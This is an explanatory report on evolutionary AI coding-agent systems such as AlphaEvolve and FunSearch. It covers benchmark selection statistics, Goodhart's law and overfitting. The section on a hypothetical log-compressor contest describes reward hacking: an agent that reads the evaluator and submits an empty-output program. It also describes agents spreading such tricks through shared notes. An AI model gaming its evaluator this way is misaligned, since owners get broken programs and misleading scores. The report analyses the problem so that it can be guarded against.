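# Choosing among competing AI-written programs by benchmark score: how evolutionary agent teams work and where they go wrong

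## How AI-written programs are generated, scored and discarded

An evolutionary coding agent is a system that uses language models to write new versions of a program and an automatic test to select which versions to keep. The user provides a description of the task, a starting program that does it badly, and code that can score any other attempt. The system generates hundreds or thousands of variants, scores them, discards the poor ones and prompts the models to improve the good ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known example, and several open-source projects work the same way. Engineers and mathematicians use these systems for problems where nobody knows the best answer but a computer can measure how good an answer is, such as packing circles into a square or making code for graphics chips run faster.

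In this report, a *candidate* is one program submitted for scoring. The *evaluator* is the code that runs a candidate and returns a pass, a fail or a score. The *benchmark* is the fixed set of tests or workloads the evaluator uses to score every candidate. The *intended result* is what the program's owner wants from it, whether or not the benchmark measures that.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a program that compresses its server logs and can later restore them exactly. It assigns the task to 100 AI agents, which are language models that can take actions, such as editing files and running code, and see the results. The benchmark is ten log files totaling 1,000 megabytes. The evaluator runs each candidate program on the ten files and adds up the size of the output, and the program with the smallest total wins.

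### The loop

The owner first supplies a plain-language description of the task, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be very crude. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) accepts single-line functions that return constants, as long as the complete program runs. Comments in the code mark the blocks that the models may rewrite, and the rest of the code stays fixed.

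The evaluator takes more care, and it remains the owner's job even in the commercial version of AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* assigns the models, the program database and the prompt-building component to Google and the evaluator to the customer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems spent many months finding the hidden constraints that steered it toward valid solutions. The experts knew what they wanted, but they had never needed to write much of it down before.

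With those pieces in place, the loop is short:

```
archive = [ (start_program, evaluate(start_program)) ]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents   = choose(archive)            # favours high scores
    prompt    = task + parents + their scores
    candidate = language_model(prompt)
    result    = evaluate(candidate)        # a fail, or a score
    if result is not a fail:
        add (candidate, result) to archive
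        drop or sideline low scorers

return the highest-scoring program in archive
```

For the compressor, the score would be minus the number of bytes, so that higher is better.

The model responds to each prompt with a whole new program or, if the code is long, a list of edits, each specifying a passage to find and its replacement. The evaluator then runs the result. Since a full evaluation may take hours, AlphaEvolve can test in stages, running a new program on a few small cases first and moving on to harder ones only if the program does well. For example, if a compression program crashes on one short file, the evaluator doesn't run it on the other nine.

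Systems differ in how they handle unsuccessful programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a strict system that returns only correct programs near the top of the ranking to the database. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that keeps every candidate and its score but stops choosing poor ones as parents. The two policies have much the same effect on the next round, because what matters is which programs the models see when they write the next version.

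### Filtering, best-of-n and inheritance

An evaluator can guide a search in three quite different ways, and reports about AI-written code do not always make clear which one they describe.

A *pass/fail filter* keeps every candidate that passes, without ranking them. The log company might accept any compressor that brings the ten files under 70 megabytes. The important measure of a filter is its rate of *false accepts*, which are wrong candidates that the evaluator passes.

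*Best-of-n by score* generates n programs from the task description alone and keeps the one with the highest score. Each program is generated without using the others, so the method is also called *independent sampling*. The scores affect only the final choice.

*Evolution with inheritance* uses the scores of earlier programs to guide the writing of each new one. In the general form described by Liu and colleagues, a search strategy uses the database of everything evaluated so far to pick a parent program, a kind of change to request (a small refinement, a structural redesign or a free rewrite) and optionally some other programs as inspiration. The model writes the next candidate from these. A feature that helped an ancestor win can therefore turn up in all its descendants, regardless of why it helped.

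*OpenEvolve* (2025), the post that launched the open-source system of that name, shows how improvements accumulate in a run that tried to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The starting program arranged the circles in concentric rings and reached about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal arrangement had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a staggered grid had reached 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser instead of a fixed pattern and reached 2.634, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. The developer also contributed to that last jump by enlarging the population and rewriting the instructions to suggest optimisation techniques when progress stalled.

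### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

Researchers were evolving code decades before language models existed. Genetic programming, the field that began this work, keeps a population of programs and changes them with fixed operations, such as swapping pieces between two parent programs. These operations don't depend on what the code computes, and someone has to design a suitable set for each new problem.

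Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues replaced those operations with a language model in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Their system, FunSearch, evolves one short function inside a fixed skeleton. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. The skeleton builds a set greedily, one point at a time, and the evolved function determines which point to try next. FunSearch takes two earlier functions from its database, labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and leaves the body of version 2 blank for the model to fill in. The evaluator checks that the resulting set is a cap set and, if so, scores the program by the set's size. Programs that produce an invalid set or exceed their time or memory limit get no score,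 and FunSearch discards them.

FunSearch used a model that was small by later standards and compensated by drawing around a million samples from it. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs reached that size. The result was therefore selected from 140 runs of the evolutionary loop, and a single winning program shown in another paper may have been selected in the same way.

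AlphaEvolve uses the same approach as FunSearch with stronger models. It evolves entire files, hundreds of lines long and in any language, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and can run evaluations of a single candidate in parallel for hours. It can also optimise for several scores at once and use a separate language model to grade qualities that are hard to code, such as simplicity. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) still describes it as two parts, a generator that mutates the better programs and an evaluator that the user usually supplies. Google has used the system on its own data centres and chips as well as on open mathematical problems.

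The open systems vary this design. OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs with far fewer samples. GEPA began as a way to improve the written instructions given to language models, and *optimize_anything* (2026) extends its search to any text, including code. EvoX adds an outer loop that measures how much the best score has risen over a window of recent attempts. If the rise is too small, a language model writes a new strategy for choosing parents, while the archive of programs stays the same.

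### Archives, islands and diversity rules

A loop that always builds on the current best program soon fills up with near-copies of it, and the run stalls if that program can't be improved further. Most of the machinery in these systems exists to keep lower-scoring programs long enough for later changes to improve them.

The *archive* is the store of evaluated programs from which the system draws parents. Many systems organise it with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into a grid by features other than score. For the compressor, the features might be code length and memory use, with ten bins for each, giving 100 cells. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule, under which a new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or if it scores better than the program already there. A short, simple compressor that gets the logs down to 75 megabytes can then stay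 in the archive alongside an elaborate one that reaches 62, because the two belong in different cells.

*Islands* are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange programs. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one from a single top program taken from a surviving island. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) also lets programs migrate, but it keeps each island's best program from migrating so that one success does not take over everywhere. FunSearch's policy spreads high-scoring ideas fast, whether they are good or bad.

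Systems also differ in how they choose parents. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules ranks the programs on an island and selects the program of rank r with probability proportional to 1/r^α, where α sets how greedy the search is. With ten programs and α = 1, the best one becomes the parent about 34 per cent of the time and the worst about 3 per cent. At α = 2 the best one's share rises to about 65 per cent, and at α = 0 all ten are equally likely. Another of its rules lowers the chance of selecting programs that already have many offspring. According to the methods section of *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, FunSearch first groups programs that have identical scores on every input. It then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature". T falls as the island fills, which makes high-scoring groups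 more likely to be picked, until T resets and the probabilities become more even again. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

Some systems also reject near-duplicates. ShinkaEvolve turns each program into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares it with the lists for other programs on the island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, another language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. OpenEvolve has a similar optional filter, and its documentation uses a threshold of 0.99 as an example.

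To keep its candidates diverse, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) records a separate score for every test case and keeps the candidates that are best on at least one, unless another candidate matches or beats them on every case. Candidates that lead on more cases become parents more often. A new version must beat its parent on a small batch of cases before it gets a full evaluation. With the log files, *GEPA* would keep a compressor for being the best on the mail server's log alone, even if it was mediocre on the other nine files, because a later program might be able to use its technique.

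### Agents that share files

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model only generates code from a prompt. It doesn't run the code before returning it or investigate why an earlier version failed. Fixed rules control the rest of the loop. Since early 2026, several groups have given agents control of more of it.

*AVO* (2026) describes the older systems as Generate(Sample(P)), where P is the record of past programs and scores. A rule samples from the record, and the model generates from the sample. AVO replaces both steps with Agent(P, K, f). The agent gets the whole record, a body of reference material K and the scoring function f, and decides how to work until it has something to commit. Peng and colleagues put one long-running agent on each island. Between submissions, the agent can write test scripts, create its own data and measure how its program behaves. It sees a summary of the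 best programs on neighbouring islands and can open the code of any of them, but it doesn't have to use them.

In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system built for teams of agents, each agent works in its own workspace, and all of them read and write a shared set of folders. One folder holds past attempts and their scores, another holds notes on what the agents have learned, and a third holds "skills", which are reusable procedures with the scripts to carry them out. The agents mostly learn of each other's findings by reading these folders rather than by exchanging messages. Periodic prompts remind them to take and organize notes, and to change direction when the score stops improving. Inheritance is more literal in *AgentGA* (2026), where each new agent receives copies of its parents' workspaces, including the code, recorded attempts and notes.

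Qu and colleagues compared these styles on a task from Anthropic, making a small program finish in fewer processor cycles, and used the same language model throughout. OpenEvolve ran 363 evaluations, of which 12 improved on the best score so far, and finished at 2,740 cycles. A single CORAL agent ran 56 evaluations, of which 24 were improvements, and reached 1,350 cycles. Four agents sharing folders ran 596, of which 54 were improvements, and reached 1,103. The evaluation counts make the agents look somewhat more efficient than they were, because an agent can test privately before it submits and those tests aren't counted. This doesn't affect the final cycle counts.

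In a shared workspace, a new program inherits explanations, habits and tools as well as the code and score passed on in the older loop. This includes any notes earlier agents wrote about the evaluator.

### Four ways to win the compressor contest

In the example of the 100 agents, suppose an ordinary compressor shrinks the ten files from 1,000 megabytes to 80. The owner also holds ten newer logs of the same total size, which neither the agents nor the selection process uses. Four submissions stand out, and the figures are made up to show the contrast.

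| How the candidate wins | Ten benchmark files | Ten new files | Restores the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 61.0 MB | 61.2 MB | Yes |
| Luck | 60.7 MB | 61.9 MB | Yes |
| Fitting the ten files | 48 MB | 66 MB | Yes |
| Missing check | 0 MB | 0 MB | No |

Nearly every log line comes from a few dozen message templates, so the skilful program stores each template once. It also records each timestamp as the difference from the previous one. Both methods work on any log these servers write.

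The lucky program uses the same idea. Suppose twenty agents arrived at it, and their versions differ only in details that don't make a program better in general, such as the size of the blocks they split the input into. One block size happens to suit these ten files. Each program's output size is the same on every run, so repeating the test would give the same winner. The luck comes from which ten files the owner picked. In a contest on speed, random variation in timing would add to it. We can use probability theory to estimate how much luck to expect from a given number of candidates.

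The program that fits the ten files has a built-in dictionary of the user names, addresses and session numbers that occur in them. The evaluator counts the program's output but not its length, so the dictionary doesn't add to the total. Most of the dictionary is useless on new logs. This is *overfitting*, a gain in score on the benchmark's particular cases without a matching gain on new cases. A line of descendants can overfit without any agent opening the files, if each generation keeps whatever change lowered the total. The lucky program is also slightly overfitted, though in its case the overfitting came from choosing among finished programs.

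The last program writes an empty file for every input. Zero bytes is the lowest possible score, and the evaluator never tries to restore the input, so it ranks this program first. That makes the program a false accept and also an *exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by doing the task. FunSearch's cap-set evaluator prevented this by checking validity before it counted anything. An owner would notice a score of zero, but a program that drops the fractions of a second from every timestamp might score 50 megabytes and look like good work.

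*Reward hacking* is behaviour by an agent that raises its score while defeating the purpose of the task, whether or not anyone prohibited it. An agent is reward hacking if it reads the evaluator, sees that nothing ever restores the files and submits the empty-output program, even if the instructions never mentioned restoring. An exploit can also come from an ordinary bug, such as a compressor that loses the last block of each file. In either case, selection keeps the program because its score is better.

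The categories overlap. For example, a program could contain complete copies of the ten files and output a single byte identifying which one it was given. It would restore all ten perfectly, and so pass a check on restoration, with a total output of ten bytes. This is an extreme case of overfitting, and it also exploits an evaluator that doesn't count the program's length.

To tell whether a program's high score reflects skill, the owner also needs its score on hidden tests. *Visible tests* are tests whose content or results the agents or the selection process can use. *Hidden tests* are used only to judge the result, never to choose or improve candidates. A test that agents cannot open is still visible if its scores affect selection. Peng and colleagues, for example, scored programs that pack items into bins on 100 sequences that the agents could not read, but these were visible tests because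 the scores decided which programs survived. Their hidden tests were 20 standard instances and 100 freshly drawn sequences, which they kept for measuring the finished programs.

How far the damage spreads depends on the arrangement. A filter set at 70 megabytes accepts all four compressors, and the owner might still pick the skilful one. Best-of-n returns the empty-output program only once. Under evolution, that program becomes the favoured parent, and the next prompts present it as the best work so far. In a team with shared folders, an agent may also leave a note explaining the trick. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents to test whether others would then adopt the trick.

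## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Whether the skilful compressor beats the lucky, overfitted and broken ones depends on how rare good candidates are, how often the evaluator passes bad ones, how much error the scores contain and how many candidates compete. Basic probability theory can turn these quantities into predictions. Most of the predictions are discouraging, but the best-known one, about reusing a test set, has proved too pessimistic where researchers have checked it.

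### Filters and false accepts

Suppose that a share p of all candidates is correct, that the evaluator passes every correct one, and that it passes each wrong one with probability b. Out of N candidates, about Np are correct and pass, and about N(1 − p)b are wrong and pass. The share of passing programs that is correct is therefore

```
p / (p + (1 − p)b)
```

If b is 0.5 per cent, the evaluator catches 199 of every 200 wrong programs. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are correct. Then 10,000 candidates include 100 correct programs and 9,900 wrong ones, of which about 50 pass, so 67 per cent of the passing programs are correct. On a harder task, where only 0.1 per cent of candidates are correct, 10,000 candidates include 10 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so only 17 per cent of the passing programs are correct. The percentage falls, even though the evaluator is equally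 strict, because the harder task produces about ten times as many wrong programs for each correct one.

N cancels out of the formula, so ten times as many agents would not change these percentages, but they would raise the chance that at least one candidate passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a system that submits a random passing candidate. The system's chance of being right is the share above multiplied by the chance that at least one candidate passes. In the 0.1 per cent case, 100 candidates give a 45 per cent chance that at least one passes and a 7.5 per cent chance that the system submits a correct program. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of a correct program rises to 16.6 per cent, and it cannot exceed 16.7 per cent however many candidates there are.

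Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying again until the tests passed. They drew at least 200 programs per task from a range of models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They filtered the programs with the original tests, then checked them with a much larger set. For many of the weaker models, a program that passed the filter was still less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, and more retries cannot close that gap. Most of the effect came from a subset of exercises with poor tests, as one would expect from the formula.

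Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a program that passes the tests on a later attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on an earlier attempt. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation that uses values from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In the calculation, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87 per cent of the time. The rest are hard and it solves them 13 per cent of the time. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84 per cent of the time. If the first attempt fails and the second passes, the figure is 58 per cent, and on the third attempt it is 42 per cent, because a task the model has already failed twice is almost certainly a hard one. If the harm from shipping a wrong program equals the benefit from shipping a correct one, it is best to stop after two attempts.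 In the actual experiments, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted.

An evaluator with b at 0.5 per cent would be unusually good. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) measured b for programs written by two small models on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. A single test passed 80 to 86 per cent of the wrong programs, and ten tests together passed 51 to 60 per cent. If the tests' mistakes had been independent, all ten together would have passed only 10 to 23 per cent. A wrong program that passes one test is therefore much more likely than average to pass the next. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example of a program that passes all of a benchmark's official tests but fails on a newly generated valid input.

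The rate also depends on which model writes the programs. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the opposite trend that Stroebl and colleagues reported, because they counted false accepts as a share of *passing* programs, while Iyengar counted them as a share of *wrong* ones. If the weak model solves 5 per cent of attempts at some task and the strong one 85 per cent, Iyengar's rates imply that 22 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 5 per cent of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch, so an owner who upgrades the model can't assume that b has stayed the same.

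More opinions help only if they differ. Iyengar also studied language models that judge answers, as they sometimes do in AlphaEvolve. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of all wrong answers. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51 to 53 per cent. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change reduced the share by a quarter.

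### Luck and the optimizer's curse

A filter gives a yes or a no, whereas the log company's contest ranks programs by score. A score is the sum of the program's true value to the owner and an error from the particular test cases or noisy timing. Suppose that value and error are independent and that each varies across candidates along a normal bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will be about 3.5 above the mean. Because value and error contribute equally to the spread, each accounts on average for half of that lead, or about 1.8.

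| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

When the values and the errors have unequal spreads, the share of the winner's lead that is real equals the variance of the values divided by the variance of the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this for normally distributed values and errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If the standard deviation of the errors is a third of that of the values, 90 per cent of the lead is real.

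Under these assumptions, a larger contest still finds a better program, and the top scorer is still the best choice, but an owner who trusts its score will on average overestimate how good it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem for businesses choosing between projects. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will disappoint on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours the ones that erred upward. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. For options whose true values differ, a mistake in their simulation made the original paper understate the problem. With true values one standard deviation apart, it gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected to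 0.54 in 2007.

The same arithmetic explains the lucky compressor, one of twenty similar programs that would all reduce new logs to about 61.9 megabytes. The best of twenty draws lies about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. If the choice of block size varied the benchmark total with a standard deviation of 0.64 megabytes, the best of the twenty would score 60.7. That is 1.2 megabytes smaller than the program would manage on new logs, and enough to beat the skilful program at 61.0.

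An owner who knows the size of the error can shrink the winning score to a realistic figure, as Smith and Winkler recommend. This makes the estimate of the program's performance more accurate but does not help the owner choose a better program. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a similar correction to language model leaderboards and finds that it reduces score inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

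### Rare exploits

The bell curve describes the error in an ordinary program's score. The empty-output compressor doesn't fit on it at all. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit and that an exploit outscores all honest work. The best-scoring of n candidates is then an exploit unless all n are honest, so with q standing for the exploit rate, the chance that an exploit wins is

```
1 − (1 − q)^n
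```

For q = 0.001, the chance of at least one exploit is about 10 per cent with 100 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99.97 per cent with 8,000. A reviewer who reads 100 candidates at random has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no exploit and could reasonably conclude that the agents behave well. A contest among all 8,000 will still almost certainly pick one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes such a winner, a transaction scheduler that left out nearly all the transactions, found after searches totalling 8,000 candidates.

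This changes the advice about how many candidates to generate. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is a genuine breakthrough and 1 in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores it. The winner is a breakthrough if the candidates include at least one breakthrough and no exploits. The chance of that is 57 per cent with 100 candidates, peaks at 72 per cent with about 240, then falls to 37 per cent with 1,000 and close to zero with 8,000. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top scorer is correct approaches the share of correct programs at the highest score that any candidate can reach. If only exploits can reach that score, the share is zero, however good the evaluator is at lower scores.

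These figures assume independent sampling, where q stays fixed. With inheritance, q rises as soon as the first exploit enters the archive. Suppose the archive holds ten programs, ShinkaEvolve's rank-based rule chooses parents with α = 1, and a child of an exploit keeps the flaw nine times out of ten. The first exploit takes rank 1 and is chosen as the parent 34 per cent of the time, so the chance that the next candidate is an exploit jumps from 0.1 per cent to about 31 per cent. That chance rises to 46 per cent when exploits hold the top two ranks and 56 per cent when they hold the top three. After taking around 1,000 candidates to find the first exploit, the search needs only about 15 more to fill the archive with exploits.

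The calculation leaves out islands, duplicate checks and the other diversity rules, all of which slow the takeover. It also applies to a genuine breakthrough, which spreads through the archive at the same speed.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Luck and exploits are both instances of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

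The luck shown in the table above is called *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting programs for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for errors that raise the score, and no choice of measure avoids this completely.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. Among ordinary compressors, a smaller output means a better program, but an output near zero bytes means the program has discarded the data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

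*Causal* Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes on the measure or on something correlated with it. If the log company notices that its best compressors use a lot of memory and tells the agents to use more, it may get programs that use more memory but compress no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case where the owner creates the conflicting goal by offering a reward, as in the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. An agent told to maximise a benchmark score has a similar incentive to raise the score without doing what the owner wants.

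*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category covers too much, and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about ordinary regression. For choosing programs, the distinction between regressional and extremal cases matters most, because adding candidates helps in regressional cases but hurts in extremal ones.

The deciding factor is how often very large errors occur. A bell curve has *light tails*, meaning that large deviations become rare extremely fast, while under a *heavy-tailed* distribution they stay fairly common. Suppose true values still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Candidates that score above 3 then have an average true value of about 1.3. The average drops to 0.3 for scores above 10 and to 0.03 for scores above 100, which is hardly better than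 picking a candidate at random. A true value near 10 occurs about once in 10²³ candidates, but an error that large occurs once in 1,000, so a score of 10 is nearly always due to a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, raising the score required for acceptance eventually brings the average true value back to its level with no selection. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the required score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

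Both of Kwa and colleagues' selection theorems assume that error and value are independent, which they say seems to be false in practice. When they measured the scores from two reward models, which are language models trained to predict human ratings, the tails looked light. But if an evaluator has an unguarded flaw that lets one candidate in 1,000 score far above the rest, the scores have a heavy tail for practical purposes. Kwa and colleagues mention capping the score as a protection in their setting, but a cap doesn't help much in a contest, because a program that exploits the flaw only has to outscore the other candidates.

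Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then picked the best of n answers according to an imitator. As n grew, the imitator's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then declined. The large model's score followed R = d(α − βd), where α and β are constants for each imitator and d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures selection strength. They fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Selection strength grows slowly, with d rising from about 1.9 at 100 answers to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. Selecting with imitators trained on more data gave better results. Normally distributed error alone would have let the large model's score keep rising, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the cause was either a different kind of noise or another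 variety of Goodhart's law. Their evaluator was a neural network grading text, so the formula may not apply to tests that run code.

### Reusing one test set

The analysis so far assumes that each candidate's error is an independent random draw. But in an evolutionary search, thousands of candidates are scored on the same ten log files, and the scores of earlier programs influence how new ones are written. This allows *adaptive overfitting*, where information about the test cases enters new programs through the scores.

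Repeated scoring on the same benchmark can raise a score substantially without any gain in ability. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 400 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that reports only the percentage correct. By luck, the best sheet will score about 55 per cent. If the guesser flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 per cent, then answers each question by majority vote across all 400 sheets, the resulting sheet will score about 69 per cent. This works because each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines it. The guesser would still get 50 per cent on new questions.

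In general, when someone picks the best of k fixed candidates on n test cases, the inflation grows roughly with √(ln k / n). When each submission can depend on earlier scores, it can grow with √(k / n), which is much faster. Blum and Hardt described an attack like the one above in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine-learning contests with public leaderboards. Their remedy is to publish a new best score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and to round published scores. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score again. This hides small lucky gains, so the guesser can't combine them.

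Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a more general tool in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst works freely with one set of data, while an algorithm controls access to a second set, the holdout. To evaluate an idea, the algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the result from the analyst's own set, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The algorithm can answer an enormous number of questions this way, provided that only a limited number expose a disagreement. In a demonstration on random data, where no method can do better than 50 per cent, ordinary reuse of a test set produced an apparent accuracy above 60 per cent, while the algorithm's answers stayed near 50.

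Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops much like those in this report, except that the models rewrote their own instructions instead of programs. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. The researchers also scored the results on 600 hidden items. The final visible score exceeded the hidden score by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 visible items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

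Hu and Tang found the same thing in GEPA, the system that keeps a candidate if it is best on even a single case. With 16 visible items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the gain on hidden items was 19.2. On a task of classifying bank customers' queries, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the actual gain was 1.2. When they restarted GEPA from its own best program, it reported another 25 points on each task, but the actual gains were 1.6 and 4.1. The reported gains are based on the scores GEPA uses internally to select candidates. The original GEPA paper reported its results on separate test sets.

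In theory, a loop can get steadily worse while its log shows steady progress. Suppose every proposed change makes the program one point worse, each score has an independent error of five points, and the loop draws new test items every round. With four proposals per round, at least one will look like an improvement 89 per cent of the time. The loop then accepts it and logs a gain, although the program has lost a point. Hu and Tang derive this result but didn't see the decline in their main experiment. On the bank task, loops with 16 items ended 0.6 points below their starting instruction, which is within the margin of error, while their visible scores rose by 12.5 points.

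Reusing the items may have protected those loops. A version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and the next challenger has to beat that score. This works like Blum and Hardt's margin, though nobody designed it. It fits Hu and Tang's finding that, with 16 items, later accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 expected with fresh items. But some real improvements may also be rejected. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new items every round, the final result was no better.

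### What happened when researchers re-tested old winners

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, provided a natural experiment on adaptive overfitting. Throughout the 2010s, researchers competed repeatedly on the same test images and built on whatever had scored well before. If they had overfitted to those images, much of the later record-holders' lead should have come from that overfitting.

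Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, then re-tested many published models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A model that was one point better than another on the old images was on average slightly more than one point better on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting would have made the gains of later models shrink on the new images. The researchers attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. They found a similar result on CIFAR-10, a set of small images that had been reused just as much.

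Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, provides a second check. During a contest, participants see their scores on a public test set and can resubmit many times. A private set, used once, determines the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two sets for more than a hundred contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though contestants had money and reputation to gain from a high public score.

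One reason is that the test sets are large. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, so at 75 per cent accuracy the standard error of a score is about 0.2 percentage points. Even the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. For a program that gets half of 16 items right, the standard error is 12.5 points. Another reason is that competing models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that image classifiers agree on far more of their answers than their accuracy alone would imply. A thousand similar models therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. The same applies to many agents running the same language model.

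### Which assumptions decide the matter

The ImageNet and Kaggle results are good evidence that people can reuse a large test set many times without much harm. They apply to AI-written programs when the conditions are similar, but the conditions often differ in three ways.

The first difference is the amount of test data. Ten log files, or a few dozen workloads for a graphics chip, are closer in number to Hu and Tang's 16 items than to 50,000 photographs. A single file may contain millions of lines, but they come from one server in one period and the same tricks tend to work on all of them, so the number of independent cases is nearer to ten than to millions. Repeating a noisy timing run a hundred times reduces the timing error but not the error that comes from the choice of files.

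The second difference is that a candidate program can manipulate its own score. It runs inside or beside the evaluator and can skip work that nobody checks, return an answer it stored earlier or interfere with the clock. An image classifier only returns labels, and the evaluator counts how many are right, so the classifier can't score above 100 per cent or make a wrong label count as correct. ImageNet's exploit rate was therefore effectively zero, and its re-tests don't show what happens when the exploit rate, q, is one in 1,000.

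The third is how the search uses its scores. The guesser's majority vote works only if someone sets out to extract information from a test, and the people who built image classifiers were mostly trying to build good ones. An evolutionary loop keeps whatever raised the total, thousands of times in a row, whether or not the program is better at the task. An agent that can read the evaluator may also notice a shortcut long before a blind search would.

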